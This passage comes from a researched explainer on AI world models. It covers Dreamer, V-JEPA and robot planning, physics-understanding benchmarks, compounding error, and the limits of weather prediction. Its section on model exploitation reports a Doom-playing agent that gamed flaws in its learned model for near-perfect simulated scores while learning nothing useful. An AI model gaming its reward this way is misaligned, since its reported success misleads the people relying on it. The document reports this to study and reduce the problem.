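Minecraft is a harder test of looking ahead because every game takes place in a new world and finding a diamond requires many steps. The player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and build an iron pickaxe before digging for diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find one.

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without any human examples, earning a point for each of 12 items along the way. It practised for 100 million steps, equivalent to about 58 days of non-stop play. All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond in that time, but by the end of training they were finding diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes, each of which lasted up to 30 minutes. The researchers had also made the controls easier, so the agent could break a block without holding a key down for long and craft an item with a single command.

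DreamerV3 compared better with model-free agents. Three of them, given the same number of steps, never found a diamond, and the best averaged 7.1 points to DreamerV3's 9.1. On a separate set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, DreamerV3 did better with 100 million frames than model-free agents had done with a billion, although the designers of those agents weren't trying to save data.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 on a stricter version of the diamond task. It could learn only from recordings of people playing, and it had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard, even for crafting. It obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. Experienced players need 20 minutes on average, so most should manage it within the hour.

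Practising inside its own world model still helped Dreamer 4, raising its success rates and letting it reach each item sooner. Dreamer 4 also made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for another agent that the researchers trained to imitate the same recordings. That agent started from Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text. Because the two agents started from different networks, this comparison is less informative than the one between Dreamer 4 before and after practice.

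Hafner and colleagues tested the model's accuracy separately by having a person play inside it. The person could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding in a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model. So an agent can have a fairly accurate model for short tasks and still perform far below human level on a long one. Agents can also play well with a poor model, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes.

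### Moving objects in unfamiliar rooms

To test whether a learned model works in new places, Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in its training recordings. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot movements and has no world model. Each robot had ten trials per task in each lab, and the table shows the average success rates.

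| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better than Octo on every task that involved an object, though it had learned from about 23,000 robot recordings and Octo from more than a million. This is good evidence that training on internet video first can reduce the number of robot recordings a model needs. The exact figures are less reliable. The robot succeeded more often at picking up a box and moving it than at grasping the box alone, even though the longer task includes a grasp. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

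Planning was so slow that moving a cup could take nearly five minutes, while most people could do it in a few seconds. Assran and colleagues also tested the planner based on Cosmos, but in only one lab. It reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Each attempt at that task would have taken more than an hour.

### Robots with and without a world model

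In 2026, several teams compared robots with and without a world model on the same tasks. Many tried to beat π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) presents a world-action model that succeeded in 78.8% of trials across four tasks on real robots, compared with 65.0% for π0.5. However, the two systems differ in more than the world model.

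A world model doesn't guarantee a better policy. In the simulated tasks of *XGenAct* (2026), a new world-action model succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 26% for π0.5. Two other world-action models that generate future images succeeded only 12% and 14% of the time.

Comparing a single policy at different stages of training reduces the differences between systems. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) tested a policy on four real-robot tasks. After learning by imitation, the policy succeeded in an average of 43.4% of attempts. After more practice with feedback from a world model, it succeeded in 75.1%, 13.7 percentage points more than π0.5. Some of the gain may come from the extra practice rather than the world model, though, and other kinds of feedback might also have helped.

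*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) better isolates the effect of the world model. The researchers gave the same starting policy equal amounts of practice with two world models, one of which followed the robot's commands more faithfully. On four real tasks, including stacking cups and packing boxes, the policy that practised with the more faithful model had a success rate 12 to 24 percentage points higher. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so the lead is just three to six extra successes per task, but it appeared on all four tasks. This is the clearest sign among these results that a more accurate model produces a better policy.

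Researchers can also measure a robot model's accuracy directly by checking whether policies succeed as often in its predictions as in the test environment. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports this check for 240 sequences of robot actions. The existing models overestimated success, often showing a failed grasp as a success. A line fitted to their predictions implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. A new training method cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The test environment was itself a simulator, so this doesn't establish how well the model would predict a real robot's results.

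Fast-WAM's results suggest that a robot needs to predict the future only while it trains, not while it acts, but this is still unclear. *Fast-WAM* (2026) reports a latency of 190 milliseconds, which makes the model over four times as fast as policies that generate a future first. The young table tennis players' muscles also took about 190 milliseconds to become active.

*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) compares matched versions of both designs and reaches a different conclusion. Fast-WAM did worse in unfamiliar situations and when it had few demonstrations to learn from. The paper suggests a compromise, in which the robot predicts a compact code for what it is about to do instead of a whole video. *World Action Planner* (2026) also attributes its gains to imagining results before acting, based on comparing the same planner with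 and without that step. Perhaps a robot can rely on trained reactions in familiar situations and benefits from looking ahead mostly in unfamiliar ones.

All of these experiments compare robots with other robots. People hardly ever fail to stack cups or close a drawer, so a success rate near 80% is well below human level.

### Spotting impossible events

Tests of physical understanding compare models with people more directly. Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a ball passing through a wall, and measuring how long they look. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method for AI with 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path and either keeps going or changes course. It should change course only if a brick is in the way, so a model can't tell whether a video is possible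 from the ball's path alone.

Three people rated each video for plausibility, and the researchers took the majority verdict. For models that predict video, they measured surprise by prediction error, assuming that an impossible event should be harder to predict. They asked language models whether the event was possible. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Original IntPhys test | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
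|---|---|---|---|
| People | not listed | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, had almost solved the original test, which used simple scenes. It did little better than guessing on the new test, which has moving cameras and objects that stay out of view for longer. Its high score on the simple scenes was apparently poor evidence that it understood how objects behave in general.

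The human scores slightly overstate how well one person would do, because the majority answer of three viewers is more reliable than one viewer's answer. If the viewers' mistakes were independent, a group score of 92.4% would correspond to about 83% for one person. The models' scores were also favorable, because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best main-set result from about a dozen runs with different settings. A large gap between people and the models would remain after either adjustment.

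The surprise measure might also underrate the models or reward them for the wrong thing. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that a score for a whole video can reflect differences unrelated to the impossible event. Other researchers have therefore used probes, like those in the Othello-GPT experiment. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on several video models scored between roughly 55% and 68%. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a probe on V-JEPA 2 scored about 58%, although a similar probe distinguished four styles of appearance 98% of the time. So the low scores aren't just due to how Bordes and colleagues measured surprise, and people still lead IntPhys 2 by a wide margin in these later results.

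Language models that can process images and video have similar weaknesses:

- On a future-prediction task in *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), people were right 80% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 70%, where guessing would give 25%.
- In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people scored between 79% and 87%, while GPT-5 never exceeded 38%.
- When asked to estimate physical quantities from a video, such models relied more on remembered facts than on the video itself, as Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantiPhy*, found.

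GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so people's lead on these tasks may have shrunk.

Video generators have trouble with physics too. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* cites a March 2026 study in which people could identify a physical glitch in the vast majority of generated videos. The best language model the researchers used as a critic caught only a fraction of them.

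On another test, Physion, a model has nearly matched people. People and models see about the first 1.5 seconds of an event, such as a ball rolling towards some blocks, and predict whether two marked objects will touch. When *Physion* (Bear, 2021) introduced the test, models that had only the video did far worse than people. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2% and people scored 74.2%. V-JEPA 2 was paired with a classifier trained on about 8,000 labelled examples of the same eight kinds of event.

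V-JEPA 2 and people had nearly equal scores but made different mistakes. When Li, Zheng and colleagues randomly split about 100 human raters into two halves, the halves' majority verdicts differed on 4.8% of the videos. The model's verdict differed from the human majority on 26.4%. V-JEPA 2 scored higher than people on scenes with linked objects (75.6% to 63.8%), while people scored higher on rolling or sliding objects (87.7% to 75.9%) and dominoes (68.7% to 58.2%).

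The researchers suspect that the model relies more on patterns in the visible scene than on working out what will happen next. Their evidence is a statistical association, so it can't establish how the model reaches its answers, but the domino results are consistent with this explanation. Whether the last domino falls depends on every domino before it, and the starting scene may give few clues about where the chain will stop. Dominoes also fall one after another, which may suit people, who seem able to imagine only one moving object at a time.

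## How do a model's own errors limit how far ahead it can plan?

In a rollout, each prediction starts from the one before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later step. Small prediction errors therefore grow as the rollout gets longer, which is called *compounding error*.

In the simplest case, each step is right with probability 0.99 and nothing later undoes a mistake. The probability that 100 steps are all right is then

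$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Raising the accuracy of each step to 0.999 increases the chance of getting 100 steps right in a row to 90%, but over 1,000 steps the chance falls to 37%. A driving model that predicts ten frames a second covers only ten seconds in 100 steps.

Later steps are often harder than earlier ones, though this example assumes they are not. A model learns from recordings of real situations, but in a rollout it has to continue from its own predictions. *SurgVista* (2026) describes this gap in video generators, which train on clean frames and then run on their own imperfect ones. If a predicted car has drifted halfway onto the pavement, few recordings show what happens next, so the next prediction is likely to be worse.

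### When errors grow and when they fade

How fast errors grow also depends on the world. Suppose the model adds a new error of up to 1 millimetre at each step, and each step multiplies the existing error by a factor $L$. After $H$ steps the total error is at most

$$1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1} \text{ millimetres}$$

| $L$ | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm |
| 1.1 | 1.16 m |

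A marble in a bowl has an $L$ below 1, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, while a pencil balanced on its tip has an $L$ above 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a similar formula and concludes that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics shrink them.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how errors grew in simulated systems whose stability they could adjust. In stable systems, the error soon levelled off. It grew much faster as a system approached instability, and too fast to plot in unstable systems. The system's behaviour affected the error more than the type of network or the training method did. A model may therefore make useful predictions far ahead for one task but only a very short way ahead for another. In an unstable system,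 even a perfect model's predictions would eventually fail, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly.

### How wrong can the value of a plan be?

An agent can get many details wrong and still choose well, as long as it correctly estimates how good each policy is. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits the error in that estimate. Rewards lie between 0 and $R$ at each step, and a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. The transition error $\varepsilon$ is the *total variation*, the most that the model can be wrong about the probability of any event at the next step. If a level crossing has a 70% chance of being closed and the model puts it at 71%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. For any policy, with true value $V$ and estimated value $\hat V$,

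$$|\hat V - V| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, a policy that earned the full reward at every step would have a value of 100. On that scale, the bound is

$$\varepsilon = 0.01:\ \frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.0001} = 99 \qquad\qquad \varepsilon = 0.001:\ \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.0001} = 9.9$$

So the lemma guarantees almost nothing about a model that is off by one percentage point per step. The bound contains $(1-\gamma)^2$ because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect all the rewards after it.

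Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the lemma overstates the danger. It lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. If the model knows the rewards and $R = 1$, the exact limit is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This gives 49.7 instead of 99, and 9.0 instead of 9.9. Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches the limit, in which, as in the 100-step example, nothing ever undoes a mistake. A machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking for good at each step. The machine's true value is 100, but the model's estimate is about 50.

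If a model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most some limit, an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate can fall short of the best policy's value by up to twice that limit, because the estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent picks.

Results are often much better than this in practice. Many systems correct errors, as the bowl does with the marble. The lemma also assumes that the model is equally bad everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the situations that the policy visits in the model, so a poor model of motorways does no harm to a driver who stays in town. Models can also be fairly accurate outside their training data. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) found that the error on unfamiliar policies, which also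 affects MuZero's model, grew more slowly when the model had more data.

### Planners that exploit the model's mistakes

A low average error over visited situations is reassuring only if the agent stays where its model is accurate, and planning can lead it elsewhere. A planner compares many actions and picks the one with the best predicted result, so it may pick a bad action because the model overestimates its result. This is called *model exploitation*. The more actions the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose result the model greatly overestimates.

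*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that learned to exploit errors in its world model. The agent trained entirely inside a learned model of a version of the video game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs and was scored on how many time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, it found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting, and it could even make fireballs vanish as they formed, but neither trick worked in the real game.

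The researchers could adjust how random the model's predictions were, using a setting called *temperature*.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Moving at random scored 210 in the game, so the agent with a nearly perfect score in the model had learned nothing useful. Adding randomness to the model made the tricks unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the model harder than it needed to be, and the game score fell again.

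*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real world. It finds that if an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, almost any imperfect model is exploitable, so improving the model usually isn't enough to prevent this. The exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly and cases where all policies are equally good, either in the model or in reality. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this either.

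The theorem doesn't say that an agent will find such a pair or that the difference will matter. The paper therefore also asks when the model can't be badly wrong about a ranking. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model and the world never disagree by more than $c$ in both directions if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\frac{c}{\varepsilon}}$$

The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. For $c = 1$, a model with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is safe for about 10 steps, and 100 steps would require $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. So planning ten times as far ahead requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate. If the tolerated disagreement can grow in proportion to the total reward, the model only needs to be ten times as accurate.

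Policies also do not always visibly exploit a model's errors in practice. Janner and colleagues found that a policy's predicted rewards closely matched its actual rewards in a simulated hopping task. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent swinging up a two-part pendulum. Both papers credit short rollouts, which give errors fewer steps to build up.

### Accurate models that lead to bad decisions

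Developers usually train a model to predict well and hope that good decisions will follow. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this on a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They trained 1,000 models and measured how accurately each predicted the next state and how much reward a planner earned with it. On data covering the full range of situations, they found no clear relationship between accuracy and reward.

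The researchers then took one good model and searched for small changes that would make the planner fail without making the predictions worse. They changed only the network's last layer, about 1% of its adjustable numbers. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, while the predictions became slightly more accurate on the test data. Since they were deliberately looking for a bad model, the result shows that this failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

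*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) suggests two reasons for the mismatch. An agent may seek out the few situations where an accurate model is wrong, or it may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many attempts to do what MuZero's developers did and train models for the decisions they support.

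Accuracy still matters, but some kinds matter more than others. The robots that learned to stack cups and pack boxes did better after practising with a model that followed their commands more faithfully, which is the kind of accuracy a planner depends on.

### Replanning

The most direct remedy for compounding error is to replan after every step, as the robot arm running V-JEPA 2-AC did. The agent then never has to act on the later, less reliable parts of its prediction.

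*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) measured how the frequency of replanning affects an agent's success, using ten learned models and 64 block-pushing tasks. The agent succeeded at an average of 33.7 tasks when it made a new plan at every step, 16.8 when it did so every four steps, and 12.9 when it did so every six. Replanning at every step required 3.8 times as many plans as replanning every four steps.

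One wide search sometimes works better than replanning. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compared the two on Push-T, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into place. With the same total amount of search, planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 attempts and replanning in 52. But in a maze, replanning did better than a single large search (89.6% to 77.1%), despite considering far fewer action sequences. *AdaReP* (2026) likewise found that no fixed replanning interval was best for all tasks and models.

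Replanning can even make results worse if the planner has the wrong goal. In *LePlanner* (2026), carrying out a whole plan on Push-T succeeded 88% of the time, while replanning after each part succeeded 52% of the time. The researchers ruled out errors in the world model and traced the problem to the goal, which scored only the state at the end of the plan. They replaced it with one that rewards reaching the target state and staying there.

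Replanning also can't undo a choice that has already ruled out the alternatives. An ambulance crew that takes the main road because of a bad forecast will see the closed barriers when it arrives, but it can't recover the time it spent getting there.

### Short rollouts from real situations

An agent that learns by practising inside its model can keep its rollouts short. Janner and colleagues started each rollout from a real situation the agent had recorded, ran the model for a few steps, and trained the policy on the results. The agent can therefore practise the end of a long task without predicting every step that leads up to it.

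On a simulated four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free algorithm did after 3 million. On the hopping task, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from.

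Janner and colleagues' original worst-case analysis implied that the best rollout length was zero, meaning no use of the model at all. Their analysis supported short rollouts only after they accounted for how well models do on unfamiliar policies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, still calls short rollouts a useful compromise. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes WoVR, a robot-training system that applies a similar idea to video by starting its rollouts from selected frames.

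The drawback is that the agent needs another way to judge what happens after the rollout ends. Dreamer uses a critic, whose estimates can also be wrong.

### Ensembles that show where a model is unreliable

A single network may give a confident prediction about something that was not in its training data. An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Their predictions tend to agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little, so disagreement is a sign that a prediction may be unreliable.

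Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience. Each network predicted a range of outcomes to account for randomness in the environment, and differences between the networks' predictions reflected a lack of data. The planner simulated 20 possible futures for each sequence of actions and replanned at every step. On most tasks, the full system did best and a single network predicting one outcome did worst. On a simulated running robot, the full system needed one-eighth as much experience as one leading model-free algorithm and 1/125 as much as another.

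Ensembles can also make long rollouts useful. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents only on existing recordings. They let each rollout continue until the networks' predictions differed more than they ever had on the recorded data. Many rollouts lasted between 64 and 512 steps. Across 12 simulated walking and running tasks, the agents scored an average of 80.1, close to the best competing method's 83.6. Stricter limits made the rollouts shorter and the scores much lower, down to 22.5 with the strictest limit.

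This seems to contradict Janner and colleagues, but the two methods have different risks. Without new experience, nothing corrects a critic that overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. A longer rollout reduces the critic's influence. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its estimate has 90% of its full weight after 10 steps but only 5% after 300. Janner and colleagues' agent kept collecting real experience, which could correct its critic. They also fixed the rollout length in advance, so a rollout could continue after its predictions had gone wrong.

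A larger ensemble also helped, with 100 networks scoring 80.1 compared with 65.9 for five. Ni and colleagues also rescaled each network's internal activity at every step, which limits how much a predicted state can change at once. Without this, predictions for the running robot began to diverge after about 10 steps. The method still did badly when a four-legged robot had to cross a maze, scoring 28.8 while a competing method scored 64.9. The researchers attribute this to narrow data, contacts that are hard to model and rewards that come too rarely. They also chose some settings by testing in the true environment, which is standard in this field but isn't possible for a robot that must work the first time.

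Networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that choosing plans by consensus helped only modestly, raising success on Push-T by 2.4 percentage points over a single model. Giving the single model three times as many candidate plans did not match this result, because the search could still choose plans that looked good only because of that model's errors.

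Further training can also correct the errors that planners find. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes training the model on situations the planner reaches, or on examples altered to make the model's predictions as bad as possible.

### Predicting further in one step

If errors grow each time a model's output is fed back into it, feeding that output back less often can help. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and directly predicts where it leads. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related method that generates a stretch of future states at once.

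In the 100-step example, a model that jumps ten steps at a time makes only ten predictions. If each is right with probability 0.95, all ten are right about 60% of the time, compared with 37% for the step-by-step model. But jumps are harder to predict than single steps, and the advantage disappears if accuracy per jump falls below about 0.90. Jumps are also harder to learn, because four possible actions give over a million different ten-step sequences, and most of them will appear rarely or never in the training data.

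### Keeping long videos stable

As video generators drift, colours shift, shapes distort and the scene may eventually collapse. Several methods from 2026 expose the generator to its own mistakes during training. Many build on an earlier method, Self-Forcing, which trains a generator on videos it has produced. *AlayaWorld* (2026) describes another method, Helios, which trains on histories made to look as if they had drifted, and notes that such methods usually require extra training or adjustments for each model. *SurgVista* measures how much the current model degrades each training clip and trains the model to cope with that degradation.

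Other methods check a generated video by predicting it backwards in time. *Cycle-World* (2026) trains a second model to do this and uses it to correct the generator, both in training and while generating 60-second videos. *LIVE* (2026) uses a related check in training and reports stable videos much longer than those it trained on.

*StableWorld* (2026) found that generated video rarely collapsed when the scene kept changing but often did when the camera stayed in one place, because small shifts built up from frame to frame. It discards earlier frames that have drifted so that the generator stops copying their errors. This could matter for a robot that works in the same kitchen all day.

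In *HorizonDrive* (2026), image quality stayed stable through all 19 segments of a generated drive, while a successor to Self-Forcing produced steadily worse images. Such results are hard to compare. *From Generation to Simulation* notes that claims of stability for 40 seconds or a minute are not based on a common test, and it found no analysis of how fast drift could grow in the worst case.

*HorizonDrive* measures image quality by comparing the overall appearance of generated and real frames. A generated car that smoothly turns left can score as well as one that turns right, even when the real car would have turned right.

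## How far ahead can the world be predicted at all?

Better training might teach a model which way the car turns, but it can't remove errors in measuring the starting state. In a *chaotic* system, even a tiny error of this kind grows by a roughly constant factor in each unit of time, until it is as large as the thing the agent wants to predict. If the error starts at $\delta_0$, then after time $t$ it is about

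$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The number $\lambda$, the *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast errors grow. If a prediction stops being useful when its error reaches $\Delta$, the horizon is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so large gains in precision extend it only a little. If errors double every day, measuring the starting state twice as precisely extends the horizon by one day, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely extends it by about ten.

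### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger, of the research group AI Impacts, worked through a simple case in 2023. Three discs of radius $R$ = 2 cm stand in a triangle on a level, frictionless table, with gaps of $L$ = 5 cm between them. A ball moves among them at constant speed, and a player wants to keep it there for as many bounces as possible.

Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance $\delta$ apart. They meet the first disc at slightly different points, and because the disc is curved, its surface faces a slightly different way at each. A ball that arrives off-centre by $R\sin\theta$ hits the surface at an angle $\theta$, so the two angles differ by $d\theta = \delta/(R\cos\theta)$. The bounce doubles this difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, the paths are at least this far apart:

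$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,\delta \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,\delta = 5\delta$$

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An atom is about $10^{-10}$ metres wide, and after 12 bounces an error of that size grows to at least $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if the predicted path hits the centre of the next disc, the actual path misses it.

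| Uncertainty at launch | Bounces until it reaches a disc's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold gain in precision buys 4.3 more bounces.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, arguing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating it more precisely than an atom's width. That overstates the limit. For an 80-gram ball, a rough calculation puts the quantum limit more than ten million times below an atom's width, which would allow about 22 bounces. In practice, heat, vibration and the roughness of the metal would make the ball unpredictable long before that. The correction also supports the main point, since a ten-million-fold gain in precision adds only ten bounces.

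### Learned weather forecasts

A real pinball machine is messier than this one, and few people have measured how far ahead anyone can predict it. Weather is a better test, because forecasters check their predictions against the outcome every day.

Physics-based forecasting programs solve equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, which takes the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. Longer forecasts are rollouts, made by repeatedly feeding the model's predictions back into it. The model is a world model without actions, since the forecaster does nothing to the weather. Its training data usually come from ERA5, which reconstructs about 40 years of past weather from observations.

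*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models now do better than the best physics-based ones on many common measures of accuracy and need far less computing. Leading forecasting centres have begun to run them routinely. Warnings matter most for extreme events, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that learned models struggle with extremes unlike any in their training data, and that physics-based models forecast record-breaking events better.

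Forecasters often measure skill by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the normal weather for the season. By convention, they consider a forecast useful while this correlation is above 0.6. Pangu-Weather, one of the first learned models to rival the physics-based ones, stays above 0.6 for 9.3 days when predicting the pattern of high and low pressure about 5.5 kilometres up.

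### Where the two-week limit comes from

Meteorologists have long held that detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early simulation doubled every five days. Extrapolating from that doubling rate gave a limit of about two weeks.

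Three years later, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz supplied a deeper reason to expect a limit. In the pinball example, a more precise launch always buys more bounces, at least on paper. Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is worse than this, because small eddies change faster than large ones, and so smaller errors also grow faster. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, and each step down in size takes 0.6 times as long as the one above. An error that starts in the very smallest eddies then reaches the largest systems in

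$$5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-0.6} = 12.5 \text{ days}$$

Measuring smaller and smaller eddies extends the forecast by less each time, and the total never passes 12.5 days. The numbers are only illustrative, but a limit of this kind can arise, and no measurement could overcome it. Researchers call this the *butterfly effect*, though many people use the phrase for any kind of chaos.

Detailed simulations support the idea. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig describe how tiny errors first grow around storm clouds, so that within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two nearly identical simulations have nothing in common. The differences then spread and grow, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns. Today's forecasts skip the early stages because their starting errors are too large. Selz and colleagues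 estimated that the butterfly effect will dominate only once forecasters cut those errors to about a tenth of their present size.

The exact limit is uncertain, and Vonich and Hakim list several later estimates. The meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting the errors in today's forecasts' starting conditions tenfold would extend skill to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. In simulations detailed enough to include individual storms, errors stopped growing at 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of the random errors, can preserve some skill for about 23 days.

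### A month ahead, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast from ERA5's record of the atmosphere at each of 732 moments in 2020. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to any part of the starting state would affect the forecast's later errors. They then adjusted each starting state repeatedly until the forecast matched the actual weather over the next two weeks as closely as possible.

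On average, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days, and the worst case improved by 77%. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and remained measurably better than the ordinary ones until day 33.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because making them required knowing the weather they were supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim call the result an existence proof, because it shows that some starting states lead to good month-long forecasts, though there is no known way to find them in time. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so very little of the benefit carries over from one date to another.

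It is also unclear what the adjustments corrected, but they were probably compensating in part for GraphCast's own mistakes. More accurate starting states should help any good model, yet the same adjusted states reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, on day 4, when they reduced GraphCast's by 62%. Some of this gap arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information.

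Vonich and Hakim (2026) support that suspicion in a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting states alone and made small adjustments to GraphCast's network instead, again using hindsight. The forecasts improved by a similar amount. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast's forecasts were about as good as before. Much of the apparent improvement in the starting states could therefore be a correction for errors in the model.

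*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a theoretical interpretation in which the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, while some large, slow patterns stay predictable for longer. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. In a chaotic model, a tiny change at the start has large effects weeks later. An optimiser given the later weather may be able to exploit this sensitivity by adjusting the starting conditions until the forecast matches what happened, including changes that depended on storms nobody could have foreseen. Vonich and Hakim reply that the adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors and formed physically sensible patterns. The two-week limit looks less certain than it did, but nobody has yet beaten it without using data from the period being forecast.

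### The missing butterfly

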